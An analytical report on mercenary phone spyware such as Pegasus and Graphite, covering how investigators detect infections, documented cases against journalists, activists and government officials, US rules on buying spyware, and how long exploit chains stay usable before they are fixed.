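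One version of this approach, called Zero Trust, checks each request, even when it comes from a device inside the company's network. Engineers also divide the network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into the others. Aviatrix, which sells this kind of protection for cloud systems, writes on a product page discussing Intellexa that such controls "would have contained the attack early" and blocked the theft of data. This is a sales claim about a company's network. The controls cannot stop an implant on a phone from recording a nearby conversation.

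A second argument is that spies can steal a company's secrets without hacking phones. According to Charrier and colleagues, just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in security appliances and edge devices, the equipment that connects an organization's network to the internet. Most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on computers. An organization that spent its whole security budget on phones would still need to defend this equipment.

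Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that a modern phone has full access to a company's email, messages, passwords and cloud systems, so companies should monitor and investigate phones just as they do computers. People who favor internal design share their concern but would rather take some of that access away.

### Where the views part

Six questions separate these views, and most of them are at least partly open to evidence.

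1. How do infections come to light? If investigators depend on attackers' mistakes, the record will over-represent careless attackers. Methods that also work against careful ones would make it a fairer sample.
2. How long does an exploit chain last? A chain that works for two years may have done everything its owner wanted before anyone finds it. One that lasts a week is much more likely to be a loss.
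3. What does a replacement cost, and who pays? Attrition works if the cost rises faster than governments' willingness to pay. It works less well if companies keep spare exploits, pass the cost on to customers or resell what they have lost.
4. Whom does the sample represent? Spyware companies' customers could dominate it because they carry out most attacks, or because investigators find their attacks more easily. Only in the first case would it tell us much about top-tier agencies.
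5. Does hardening hold? Apple's engineers expect many attack techniques to stop working, while Google's analysts expect attackers to adapt. A lack of known attacks on the newest phones would not settle the matter, because it would also fit the view that the best attacks go unseen.
6. What does a phone open? The answer differs between organizations, and even between two employees of the same one. If an infected phone gives access to the systems that hold the secrets, the other five questions matter a great deal to the organization. If it gives access only to conversations, they matter mainly for what people say and write.

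## How infections come to light

Whether the public record mostly shows careless attackers depends on how people find infections. Some cases begin when a target notices something odd. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes how, in February 2025, two journalists at the Serbian investigative outlet BIRN received strange Viber messages from an unknown number and took their phones to Amnesty, which linked the messages to Pegasus. A zero-click attack gives its target nothing to notice, so someone else has to detect it. Often Apple or WhatsApp does so and warns the owner, who then takes the phone to a specialist.

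### Warnings from phone and app makers

The maker of a phone or messaging app can look for attacks across all its users at once, which no outside investigator can do. Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to people in more than 150 countries. It sent at least five rounds in 2025. Security Affairs' *Apple issues spyware warnings as CERT-FR confirms attacks* lists the first four, on March 5, April 29, June 25 and September 3, and CERT-FR recorded another on December 2. In 2026, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware* described an unusual surge. One recipient, a Ukrainian soldier, knew of others in the country's military who had received the same warning.

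Apple bases its threat notifications only on its own intelligence and investigations, and describes them as high-confidence alerts that can never be certain. It doesn't reveal what triggers them, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection, and it doesn't name the attacker. The recipient learns that someone probably tried to hack the phone, but not who it was or whether they succeeded. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) points out that only a forensic examination can confirm an infection. Citizen Lab advises people to presume that a notified phone is infected, which is sensible for the owner, but the number of notifications doesn't show how many phones were infected.

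WhatsApp has sometimes been more specific, telling people that the spyware came from Paragon. But it sees only what passes through its service, so it would miss an attack through iMessage or an online ad. It may also detect an attack without learning who was behind it. According to The Hacker News (2025), WhatsApp warned fewer than 200 users about the August 2025 attacks that may have combined a WhatsApp flaw with an Apple one, and the spyware company responsible was unknown. Google sends similar warnings to Android users.

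CERT-FR, as quoted by Security Affairs, says Apple's warnings usually arrive several months after the attempted attack, though the delay varies. By then, the operator may have everything it wanted. Much of the evidence may also have disappeared, which is why CERT-FR asks recipients to leave the phone alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *France Warns Apple Users of New Spyware Campaign* adds that they should not even restart it.

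### What a phone's records can show

Amnesty International (2021) published the most detailed public account of how to examine a phone for Pegasus, alongside the Pegasus Project. The method grew out of a few cases in Morocco. The browsing history on the activist Maati Monjib's iPhone showed a visit to Yahoo's French site in July 2019 and, three milliseconds later, a redirect to a strange web address. Amnesty concluded that someone had tampered with the network connection, using either a fake cell tower or equipment at the mobile operator.

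An iPhone also records which programs, or *processes*, have used the network. On Monjib's phone and on that of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, these records listed a process named "bh". It repeatedly ran just after the phone contacted one of the suspicious addresses, in one case about ten seconds later. The same name appeared in the Pegasus code that investigators had captured in the 2016 attack on Ahmed Mansoor. This gave Amnesty a link to NSO that did not depend on web addresses.

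Amnesty then noted which other unfamiliar processes ran right after "bh" and looked for them on more phones. Many had names that imitated those of Apple's own processes, such as "launchafd" for "launchd". As customers moved from links to zero-click attacks, Amnesty also began checking the list of Apple accounts that a phone has looked up for iMessage. Two Hungarian journalists had the same two suspicious accounts in the lists on their phones, which suggests that one customer had targeted both.

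Pegasus later began to erase its traces by deleting the names of its processes from one table, but it left the matching entries in another. The phone therefore still had a record of data use by a process with no name. Amnesty never found this mismatch on a clean iPhone, which made it a sign of infection.

Crashes are another clue. On June 23, 2021, the iPhone of a Rwandan activist received dozens of iMessage notifications within minutes. The phone's crash reporter started, several messaging processes restarted, and the same thing happened again five minutes later. Pegasus was running soon afterwards. Those crashes appeared alongside other traces of Pegasus. A crash alone is much weaker evidence, since software crashes for many ordinary reasons, and experts dispute whether attacks caused the rare crashes that iVerify reported in 2025. Pegasus also appears to have stopped infected phones from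 sending crash reports to Apple, which would have hidden some successful attacks from the company.

All of this depends on records that Apple created for other purposes, and they have large gaps. Safari's history usually goes back only a few months. An ordinary backup includes only one of the two databases of network use, and the phone adds entries to that one only when it is using mobile data, according to a Citizen Lab statement quoted by The Wire. Pegasus could therefore run over Wi-Fi without leaving an entry there.

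The implant is even harder to recover. By 2021 Pegasus no longer seemed to survive a restart on iPhones, so investigators would have had to break into the phone's memory while the phone was still running. Android phones generally keep less complete logs, and newer entries may overwrite older ones.

Amnesty also released the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that, as Rappler reported, checks iPhones and Android phones for signs of Pegasus. This let people outside a few specialist labs use the method. But searching for known traces works best against spyware that someone has already studied. If a top-tier agency used an implant that no investigator had seen, investigators would have no list of its process names to search for.

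### Servers, leaks and official records

An implant has to send the data it collects to a server, and investigators can search for these servers. Servers that a company sets up the same way often give the same response to a connection, which serves as a *fingerprint*. In 2018 Amnesty noticed that Pegasus servers supported an unusual combination of encryption methods. It scanned the internet for other servers with the same combination and published more than 600 related domain names.

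NSO also reused two domain names that Citizen Lab had already identified, which helped to connect the attempted hacking of an Amnesty employee to Pegasus. NSO shut down many of its servers soon after the two groups published their findings on August 1, 2018. About a month later, it was using a new design. Visitors first reached an ordinary-looking website, which sent only the intended target on to the exploit, at a short-lived address. Amnesty resumed tracking the servers by using the addresses on Monjib's phone to work out a new fingerprint.

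Amnesty says it could keep tracking these servers because of NSO's "repeated operational security mistakes". Each reused design gave investigators something to match, which supports the suspicion that careful attackers are under-represented. Scanning also finds servers rather than victims, so investigators need other evidence to establish whose phones were hacked, such as a phone's logs or the network records that Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab.

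Leaks can reveal information that isn't on any phone, such as prices, contracts and the people a customer was interested in. But they are weaker evidence of infection, as with the 50,000 phone numbers behind the Pegasus Project. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, but someone usually has to detect an attack before anyone can sue. WhatsApp, for example, sued NSO after discovering the 2019 attacks. Official inquiries can go further and get a government to admit what it did, as happened in Italy.

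### Paragon's Graphite, from warning to fix

The case began in January 2025, when WhatsApp warned people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, Paragon's spyware. Particle.news' *Citizen Lab Finds Paragon Graphite Spyware Infected Two Journalists* puts their number at about 90. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage.it, and the activists Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. Citizen Lab found a trace of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's Android phones, but not on Cancellato's.

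On April 29 Apple sent its own round of notifications. Two recipients let Citizen Lab examine their devices. One was a prominent European journalist who asked to remain anonymous, and the other was Ciro Pellegrino, head of Fanpage.it's Naples newsroom and a close colleague of Cancellato's. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports what each examination found.

The anonymous journalist's device had repeatedly contacted a server that matched a fingerprint Citizen Lab had already published and linked to Graphite. Around the same time, the device's logs also recorded an iMessage account that Citizen Lab calls ATTACKER1 and believes was used to deliver the spyware. Pellegrino's iPhone had a record of the same account. Each customer of a spyware company normally has its own servers and accounts, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single customer, which it did not identify, had targeted both journalists.

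Citizen Lab uses "targeted" for someone an operator selected and "infected" only when forensic evidence confirms that the attack worked:

| Person | Warned by | What Citizen Lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Francesco Cancellato | WhatsApp | No trace of Graphite |
| Luca Casarini | WhatsApp | Infection on seven dates from December 22, 2024 to January 31, 2025 |
| Giuseppe Caccia | WhatsApp | Infection on December 23, 2024 |
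| Anonymous journalist | Apple | Infection in January and early February 2025, and the ATTACKER1 account |
| Ciro Pellegrino | Apple | The ATTACKER1 account, but no confirmed infection |

News coverage can easily miss this distinction. For example, Particle.news reports that both journalists' iPhones were infected, but Citizen Lab did not establish that Pellegrino's was.

The anonymous journalist's device ran iOS 18.2.1 during the attack. Apple told Citizen Lab that it had fixed the exploited flaw, CVE-2025-43200, in version 18.3.1. Daily Security Review's *Graphite Spyware Used in Zero-Click iOS Attacks on European Journalists* describes the flaw as a logic error in how iPhones handled photos or videos shared through an iCloud link. Apple released the fix on February 10 but did not add the flaw to its public security notes until June 12, so for four months people who relied on those notes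 could not have known that the update blocked a spyware attack.

On June 5, in a rare official confirmation, the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the country's intelligence services acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. Theirs were the two Android phones on which Citizen Lab had found traces, so the admission is good evidence that the forensic method worked. The committee could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. Paragon offered to help investigate, but Italy's intelligence department said it refused because the work would have exposed its activities to the company.

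### Serbia in 2026

In August 2026, twelve people in Serbia contacted the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, after receiving notifications from Apple. SHARE's examinations found two more infections, both with an Android spyware called NoviSpy. SHARE's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* includes both groups in its total of at least 14 people. Citizen Lab writes that all 14 had received Apple notifications, but SHARE collected the cases and its breakdown is more precise. NoviSpy is not a zero-click tool, because installing it requires physical access to the phone.

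The twelve phones that received Apple's warning included the student activist's, which Pegasus had infected in December 2025 and January 2026. The warning therefore came at least seven months after the infection began. Experts were still examining the other eleven phones when SHARE published its findings in September, according to The Record's *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware*.

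Federalna's *Novi slučajevi špijuniranja u Srbiji* (2026) reports that the Pegasus infection of university rector Vladan Đokić's phone, which Citizen Lab announced on October 19, was also a zero-click attack. Rade Bajić, who had worked as a prosecutor on a corruption case involving government officials, had received an Apple notification in August, and the analysis of his phone was not yet complete. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) gives a new total of at least 15 people.

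As noted earlier, the dates in the student's case are still a problem. Apple released iOS 18.4.1, which Citizen Lab believes fixed the exploit, about eight months before the infection. Mascellino (2026), in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, gives the release date but does not discuss the gap. Citizen Lab's text includes no correction and does not identify the iOS version the phone was running.

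The student may not have updated the phone, in which case an attack using an already known flaw would have been enough. MacRumors' *Update Now* (2025) reported that one of the two flaws fixed in iOS 18.4.1 could let a malicious audio file run code on the phone. That flaw seems useful for an attack through a messaging app, but Citizen Lab does not say which flaw the attackers used.

The version number could also be a mistake. Apple skipped from iOS 18 to iOS 26, and it released iOS 26.4.1 in April 2026, a few months after the infection. If Citizen Lab meant 26.4.1, that would explain why it writes that Apple "subsequently" fixed the flaw and refers to a patch in "recent iOS versions". But Heise's *Bugfix Update* reports that Apple listed no security fixes for 26.4.1. That makes a misprint less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the fix could have come in a slightly earlier version, or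 Apple could have delayed listing it, as it did for four months with the Graphite flaw. CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* quotes Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab as saying that Apple's updates "have broken this particular exploit", which fits either explanation. Until Citizen Lab publishes the phone's software version, the case is poor evidence about whether Pegasus could infect fully updated iPhones that winter.

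The forensic evidence also does not identify the operator. A Serbian agency is the obvious suspect, since NSO sells to governments and the people targeted were critics of the Serbian government. Smalley states as fact that the Serbian authorities have used Pegasus against opponents. The country's intelligence agency, the BIA, dismissed the September allegations as "trivial sensationalism". There is stronger evidence of who operated NoviSpy. In 2024 investigators found that it sent stolen data to an internet address belonging to the BIA, and that it had appeared on phones after police took them away.

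### How sure a finding can be

Investigators assign levels of confidence to their findings, and sometimes they can confirm an attack but not which spyware was used. In 2023 Citizen Lab examined the iPhones of two members of Serbian civil society and confirmed that someone had attacked both through HomeKit, about a minute apart. Several Pegasus exploits had used the same route, but Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) concluded that there were too few traces to confirm which spyware it was.

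"High confidence" means that the traces point to one product and that the investigators know of no innocent explanation for them. Citizen Lab told The Wire that it had never seen certain process names in a harmless context, and had seen them only on phones that it was already confident Pegasus had infected. Although each new case relies on earlier ones, the reasoning isn't circular, because the first case rests on code captured in 2016 and some later ones rest on separate evidence, such as contact with a known server. The absence of harmless examples is stronger evidence the more uninfected phones the investigators have checked.

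A clean result is harder to interpret. It is reassuring for someone with no particular reason to worry, but much less so for someone who has received a warning. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Apple warns 100 people, the attack worked on 80 of their phones, and the logs kept usable traces on half of those 80. Investigators would confirm 40 infections and find nothing on the other 60 phones, 40 of which had also been infected. Now suppose they test 10,000 ordinary phones, of which ten are infected, and again miss half of the infections. Only five of the 9,995 clean results would be wrong.

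Critics object that outsiders must take these findings on trust. Investigators rarely publish a victim's phone data, which is private, and Citizen Lab withheld both the real name of the ATTACKER1 account and the exact dates of the student's infection. Apple also keeps its reasons secret. A text published by Girona Notícies (2023) argues that Citizen Lab and Amnesty mainly support each other's accusations. It also says that the two groups shared staff during the investigation of Omar Radi's phone, and that Citizen Lab's review of Amnesty's method was therefore not independent.

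Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirmed Pegasus infections in four of the phone backups that Amnesty had sent without any background on the owners. Of the 45 suspicious process names on Amnesty's list, 28 were also on a list that Citizen Lab had compiled itself, and Citizen Lab had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app. These results are useful support for Amnesty's method, but four positive cases are too few to show much about how often it would wrongly flag a clean phone. The two groups had also exchanged the domain names of Pegasus servers in July 2020, so their work was not entirely independent.

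Even if the complaint about shared staff is correct, it doesn't explain the confirmations from elsewhere. The Italian committee had no reason to invent surveillance by its own government, and Apple confirmed the flaw behind the attack on the anonymous journalist. The Serbian student's case has less outside support. Apple's notification indicates an attack on the phone but doesn't mention Pegasus. SHARE says that two laboratories independently confirmed its findings, but by its own account Citizen Lab confirmed the Pegasus infection and Amnesty confirmed NoviSpy on a different phone. The identification of Pegasus therefore appears to rest on Citizen Lab's analysis alone.

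## Ministers, diplomats and other officials whose phones were infected

Governments tend to publish less about infected phones than journalists and activists do. A foreign ministry may announce that Pegasus infected its diplomats' phones but refuse to say how many. News coverage often lists such announcements alongside leaked phone numbers and warnings from Apple, although these are very different kinds of evidence.

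### Three grades of evidence

A phone number on a leaked list is the weakest evidence that a phone was infected. According to Euronews' *Pegasus spyware* (2022), French President Emmanuel Macron was among 14 current or former heads of state on a leaked list of potential Pegasus targets. His inclusion shows that a customer was interested in him, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked his phone.

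The middle grade is a threat notification or a trace of an attempted attack, and the highest is an infection confirmed by forensic examination. In the two Serbian cases that Citizen Lab reported in October 2026, the rector Vladan Đokić had a confirmed infection, while the former prosecutor Rade Bajić had only a warning from Apple.

The Discover-Tech ads on sensitive networks don't reach even the middle grade. According to Smalley, these networks included those of NATO, the US Department of Defense, the International Criminal Court, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Estonia's Information System Authority. But the ads reached millions of devices, so an ad on a NATO network doesn't show that an operator had singled out anyone there. Smalley also writes that Discover-Tech's platform has infected the devices of officials and embassy staff, but describes no such case.

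### American diplomats

In late November 2021 Apple warned iPhone users around the world, including US State Department employees, that Pegasus had targeted them. *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* (Suderman, Tucker and Bajak, 2021) reports that 11 employees were hacked, all in Uganda, citing one unnamed person. Some were foreign service officers and others appear to have been local Ugandan staff. A Reuters story in The Algemeiner, *US State Department Phones Hacked With Israeli Company Spyware* (2021), cites four sources and counts at least nine employees, who either lived in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it. Those sources said the hacks took place over the previous several months.

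This was the first known use of Pegasus against US government personnel. Neither report identified who was behind it. Nobody has published a forensic analysis of the phones, so the evidence is weaker than for a documented infection, though stronger than a notification alone.

NSO said it had shut off every customer that might have been involved, but did not name any. It also said its technology cannot hack phones based in the United States. According to *UK Government Officials Infected with Pegasus* (Deibert, 2022), that restriction did not protect these employees, who were using foreign phone numbers.

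The US government then searched for more cases among its own staff. In March 2023 a senior official, speaking anonymously in a press call that the White House (2023) later published, said the search had identified the devices of 50 US personnel, in at least ten countries, as "confirmed or suspected to have been targeted". That wording covers suspected as well as confirmed targeting, so it doesn't establish 50 infections. Public reports at that point had identified fewer than a dozen diplomats, so the search found at least four times as many possible cases as were publicly known.

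### The Spanish cabinet

Spain's case has the most detailed public record, because the government took it to court. On May 2, 2022, it announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and Defense Minister Margarita Robles. Investigators later added two more ministers. El Cronista summarizes what the judge, José Luis Calama, had established by July 2023:

| Phone | Infections or attempts | Data taken |
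|---|---|---|
| Pedro Sánchez, prime minister | October 13, 2020; May 19, May 31, June 12 and December 27, 2021 | At least 2.57 gigabytes from May 19 and 130 megabytes on May 31 |
| Margarita Robles, defense | Four infections from May to October 2021 | About 9 megabytes in June, possibly more |
| Fernando Grande-Marlaska, interior | June 2 and 7, 2021 | 400 megabytes, then at least 6.3 gigabytes |
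| Luis Planas, agriculture | One attempt, June 25, 2021 | Almost nothing |

(Euronews gave the amount from Robles's phone as 9 gigabytes, which was probably a slip. Other reports, and the court, give megabytes.)

The attempt to infect Planas's phone apparently failed because the phone had a "vaccine" app. Calama noted that Pegasus can infect some phones without any action by the owner, and that the attackers used an email account for some of these infections. This would fit a zero-click attack, but the published findings don't establish how the spyware arrived.

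The government's own cyber team found the infections only after Citizen Lab reported in April 2022 that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement. Ara reports that Spain's intelligence service, the CNI, began checking for Pegasus as a result, and that inspecting each leader's phone took between 24 and 36 hours. The Audiencia Nacional (2022), the court that handled the case, dates the analysis of Sánchez's and Robles's phones to April 30. That was about 11 months after the May 2021 infections and 18 months after the earliest infection on the judge's later list.

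The first findings were also incomplete. When the government announced the case, it knew of two infections of Sánchez's phone and said there was no evidence of any intrusion after June 2021. The judge later listed five infections, the last in December 2021.

Robles played down the damage, telling a parliamentary committee in May 2024 that there was no record of classified information on the infected phones and no evidence that the attackers had taken any (Cortes Generales, 2024). She concluded that the attack had not harmed national security, though it might have harmed the ministers' privacy. She cited a cabinet decision from August 2022, but the passage she read out states only that the CNI's reports on the phones contained nothing classified, which does not establish what was on the phones themselves. Calama, by contrast, wrote that the crimes had endangered the security of the state itself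 (The Diplomat in Spain, 2023).

The judge's view seems more accurate. A prime minister's messages and conversations can be very useful to another government even if none of them is classified. The technical analysis measured how much data had left the phones, which is little evidence of what the data was. DW's *Spain says PM Sanchez' phone hacked with Pegasus* (2022) quotes El País as reporting that the government did not know how sensitive the data was.

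Nobody has established who carried out the attack. The government insisted from the start that it came from outside the Spanish state. Oriol Junqueras, a Catalan separatist leader, suggested that the announcement might be meant to distract from Spain's own spying on the independence movement. The CNI could not determine who was behind the email account. Calama wanted information from NSO and testimony from its chief executive, but Israel never answered the court's requests (five, according to The Record).

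Calama closed the case in July 2023 and reopened it in April 2024, after French authorities shared their findings on Pegasus infections in France, including those of government ministers. The French material did not identify the attackers either. In January 2026 Calama shelved the case again because the perpetrator was still unknown, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *The National Court dismisses the ‘Pegasus case’ for the second time* (2026). The New Arab notes that NSO has always denied wrongdoing.

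### Britain and Finland

The evidence in the British case is weaker than the headlines suggested. Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, wrote in April 2022 that the group had observed "multiple suspected instances" of Pegasus infections on official British networks in 2020 and 2021. One was at the prime minister's office and others involved the Foreign Office. Deibert presents the infection of government officials as fact in his title, but in the text he calls the infections only "suspected". He doesn't mention any examination of a phone or say what the attackers may have taken.

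Deibert said Citizen Lab had linked the suspected infection at the prime minister's office to an operator in the United Arab Emirates, and those at the Foreign Office to operators in the UAE, India, Cyprus and Jordan. The Foreign Office devices may have been abroad and using foreign SIM cards, as in the Uganda case. The South China Morning Post reported that NSO called the allegations false and said they could not relate to its products.

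In January 2022, Finland's foreign ministry announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of Finnish diplomats at missions abroad without any action on their part. The ministry had investigated with other authorities during the previous autumn and winter, and said the spying was over. Its head of information security, Matti Parviainen, said there were "good guesses" about how long it had lasted, but the ministry would not say how many people it affected or whether it knew who was responsible, according to The New Arab's *Finnish diplomats targeted by Pegasus spyware*. Telangana Today's *Finnish diplomats' mobile devices hacked with spyware* (2022) reported that Finland's spy chief thought a "state actor" was likely to blame.

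Finland also offers the clearest example of a rule that limited the damage. Its foreign ministry explains in *Ministry for Foreign Affairs has solved suspected espionage case* that diplomats may use phones only for public information or information at the country's lowest classification level. If staff followed this rule, even complete control of a phone would not have given the attackers the ministry's more secret documents. But the ministry acknowledged that unclassified information, or its source, may still be confidential. The rule also can't prevent spyware from recording a conversation in the same room as the phone.

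### A member of the committee investigating Pegasus

Pegasus infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former member of the European Parliament, while he was a substitute member of the Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. He served on the inquiry, known as the PEGA committee, from March 2022 to July 2023, and Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* dates the infections to around October 21, 2022, and to March 6 and 7, 2023. Citizen Lab knows of no other public case of a member being infected during the committee's work.

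Kouloglou was in a Greek hospital for surgery on the day of the first infection. Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who had earlier been targeted with Predator, visited him there. At the time, the committee was discussing its first draft report by text message and email and preparing a trip to Greece and Cyprus. The second infection came as members argued over the final text. Citizen Lab thinks the spyware would likely have captured confidential committee business, but has not recovered any stolen files.

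The attackers used a zero-click exploit that went through HomeKit and then iMessage. Citizen Lab is confident of this for the first infection and considers it likely for the second. The phone was running iOS 15.5 on both dates. Apple had fixed both parts of the exploit by February 2023, so an update would probably have blocked the second attack.

Apple also warned Kouloglou three times, but he does not recall seeing any of the warnings. The first arrived on March 2, 2023, more than four months after the first infection and four days before the second. He did not ask Citizen Lab to examine the phone until May 2026, more than three and a half years after the first infection.

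Citizen Lab found no sign that Greece, despite its record with Predator, was responsible or had ever used Pegasus. The first attack came from an Apple account also used against Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in exile, so Citizen Lab believes that the same operator targeted them and Kouloglou. The infections in Greece and Belgium also suggest a customer whose license covered several EU countries. This evidence narrows the list of possible customers but doesn't identify one, and Citizen Lab can't say whether the same customer carried out the second attack.

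Other members of the European Parliament had already faced spyware. Pegasus infected the devices of Diana Riba, a Catalan member, in 2019, before she became the committee's vice-chair. For two other Catalan members, Clara Ponsatí and Carles Puigdemont, attackers targeted staff or relatives instead, so a politician who never uses a phone for anything sensitive may still be exposed through someone else's. In 2024 Nathalie Loiseau, the French chair of the security and defense subcommittee, confirmed that she had been targeted with Pegasus, and the German member Daniel Freund announced an attack with Candiru's spyware. No infection has been publicly confirmed in either of these two cases.

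### Late discovery and little checking

The evidence doesn't support officials' use of personal phones as a general explanation for the infections. DW reports that Sánchez and Robles had state-issued work phones, and Finland's ministry had rules for what its diplomats' phones could carry. The public accounts of the American and British cases don't establish who issued the phones.

A lack of routine checking better explains why the attacks went unnoticed. Spain inspected its leaders' phones only after the Catalan revelations. The European Parliament offers its members voluntary spyware screening, but Citizen Lab suspects that too few use it. Nobody made sure that Kouloglou updated his phone or read Apple's warnings.

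Outsiders played a large part in most of these discoveries. Apple warned the Americans, and Citizen Lab alerted the British government. Finland's case is harder to judge because its ministry hasn't said what prompted its inquiry. The delay between infection and discovery ranged from a few months in Uganda to more than three years for Kouloglou. Delays of that length would usually give an operator enough time to learn what it wanted about a negotiation or a draft report.

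The public record of such cases is also incomplete partly by choice. Deibert says that Citizen Lab sometimes sees governments spying on each other, but that most of these cases fall outside its mission of studying threats to civil society. It tells the affected government only in selected cases. The small number of publicly known infections of officials is therefore weak evidence of how common they are.

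### Government rules on buying spyware

The United States first responded by restricting the companies. In November 2021, a month before the Uganda case became public, the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which makes it hard for American firms to do business with the company. One stated reason was that foreign governments had used NSO's spyware against officials and embassy workers.

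American agencies had no common rule on buying commercial spyware when the FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, or when the Drug Enforcement Administration was reportedly using Paragon's Graphite in 2022. President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14093 on March 27, 2023, to set one. The order bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses "significant counterintelligence or security risks" to the government (quoted in Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025) or significant risks of improper use by foreigners.

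The order lists circumstances that count against a product, such as its use by a foreign government to get into the devices of US personnel, its use against journalists or dissidents, its sale to governments that systematically repress their people, or a company keeping customers' data without permission. The same rules cover American and foreign products, so that a company can't escape them by moving to the United States.

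The order is not a complete ban. There is no public list of forbidden products, and the heads of certain agencies decide case by case and cannot delegate the decision. A company can improve its standing, for example by canceling a contract with a customer that abused its spyware. The order governs only what American agencies use, so it can't directly stop another government from infecting a US diplomat's phone. It can affect foreign governments only through the companies, which may become choosier about their customers if they want American business.

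Paragon has been the main test of the order. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) describes a $2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed with the company in 2024. The Biden administration soon suspended the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with another company, REDLattice. In January 2026, a federal notice recorded that the contract was being closed out.

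In a letter of April 1, 2026, ICE's acting director confirmed approving the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organizations and fentanyl traffickers. The director did not name the product but said the agency complied with the 2023 order. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had not signed another contract with "Paragon Solutions, Inc.", which leaves open whether it gets the same tool through another company.

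The risks listed in the order matter here because Italy's government had used Graphite against two activists, and investigators had found it on a journalist's phone. ICE may have a good argument that this doesn't disqualify the product, but it hasn't made one publicly. On July 23, 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), wrote that ICE and its parent department had still not given the committee's staff any of the information requested since December. Peters asked for the agency's records on compliance with the order and for details of any steps it had taken against the risk of foreign spying.

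NSO would like to follow Paragon into the American market. In the fall of 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, and then appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and longtime friend of President Trump, to lead it. *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) reports that Friedman promised to work to get the company off the Entity List. NSO has spent almost $8 million on lobbying the US government since 2020, and wrote in a court filing that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency would use Pegasus. As of May 2026, NSO was still on the list and the status of the acquisition was unclear.

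In December 2025 the US Treasury Department eased the pressure on Intellexa by lifting sanctions on three people connected with the company. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses of Predator. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told NPR that the earlier American effort against the spyware industry was starting to erode. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 100 countries have access to spyware and similar intrusion tools.

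In response to the Kouloglou case, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026) urged the EU to act, and Citizen Lab asked the European Parliament to investigate the attack, screen many more phones and report each year how many it has checked and what it found.

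## How long an exploit chain lasts before it is burned

Several officials did not learn that their phones had been infected until months or years later. The longer the exploit chain kept working during that time, the more people the attacker could reach. A chain is *burned* once someone has discovered it and the phone maker has fixed a flaw it depends on, so it no longer works on updated phones. Estimates of how long that takes range from a few weeks to almost seven years, partly because they measure different things.

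### Four clocks

The "life" of an exploit can mean any of four periods. FORCEDENTRY, the Pegasus chain from 2021, illustrates all four.

The *age of the flaw* is the time between a programmer creating a weakness and the maker removing it. FORCEDENTRY escaped its sandbox through a feature that Apple had added to its software in 2007, so part of what the attackers needed had existed for 14 years, though attackers may not have been exploiting it for that long.

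The *period of secret use* runs from the first attack until an outsider notices. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that NSO had been using the chain since at least February 2021. The end of the period is harder to date. Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the Saudi activist's phone in March and obtained a backup containing the exploit files, but nobody recognized them for months, while the exploit still worked. In August, The Record's *Bahraini activists targeted with new iOS zero-click exploit* reported that Citizen Lab had revealed the chain's existence. The researchers found the 31 files, disguised as GIFs, only when they went back to the March backup. The files matched crashes they had seen on another hacked phone.

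*Repair time* runs from the report to the fix. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on September 7, and Apple released an update six days later.

The *update lag* runs from the release of the fix until a particular target installs it. It differs from phone to phone, and there is little data on it. The RAND study *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues) leaves it out of its calculations because the date by which all users have updated is usually unknown.

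An attacker can use a chain during the last three periods. Most published lifetimes cover only part of this time, and a few start before any attack.

### Six dated cases

Six phone attacks are dated well enough to compare. Each first-use date is the earliest that investigators have made public, so the attack may have begun earlier.

| Attack | First known use | Discovery | Fix | Time from first known use to fix |
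|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 or earlier | Early 2023 | June 21, 2023, for two of its flaws | More than 3 years |
| FORCEDENTRY | February 2021 or earlier | Infection in March 2021, exploit files by September 7 | September 13, 2021 | At least 6½ months |
| BLASTPASS | About the end of August 2023 or earlier | The week before the fix | September 7, 2023 | At least a few days |
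| Graphite iMessage flaw | January 2025 or earlier | Not public | February 10, 2025 | At least 10 days |
| WhatsApp and Apple flaws | About the end of May 2025, possibly earlier | By August 2025 | August 20, 2025, for Apple's flaw | About 12 weeks |
| DarkSword | Early November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | February 2026, for the last of six flaws | At least 3 months |

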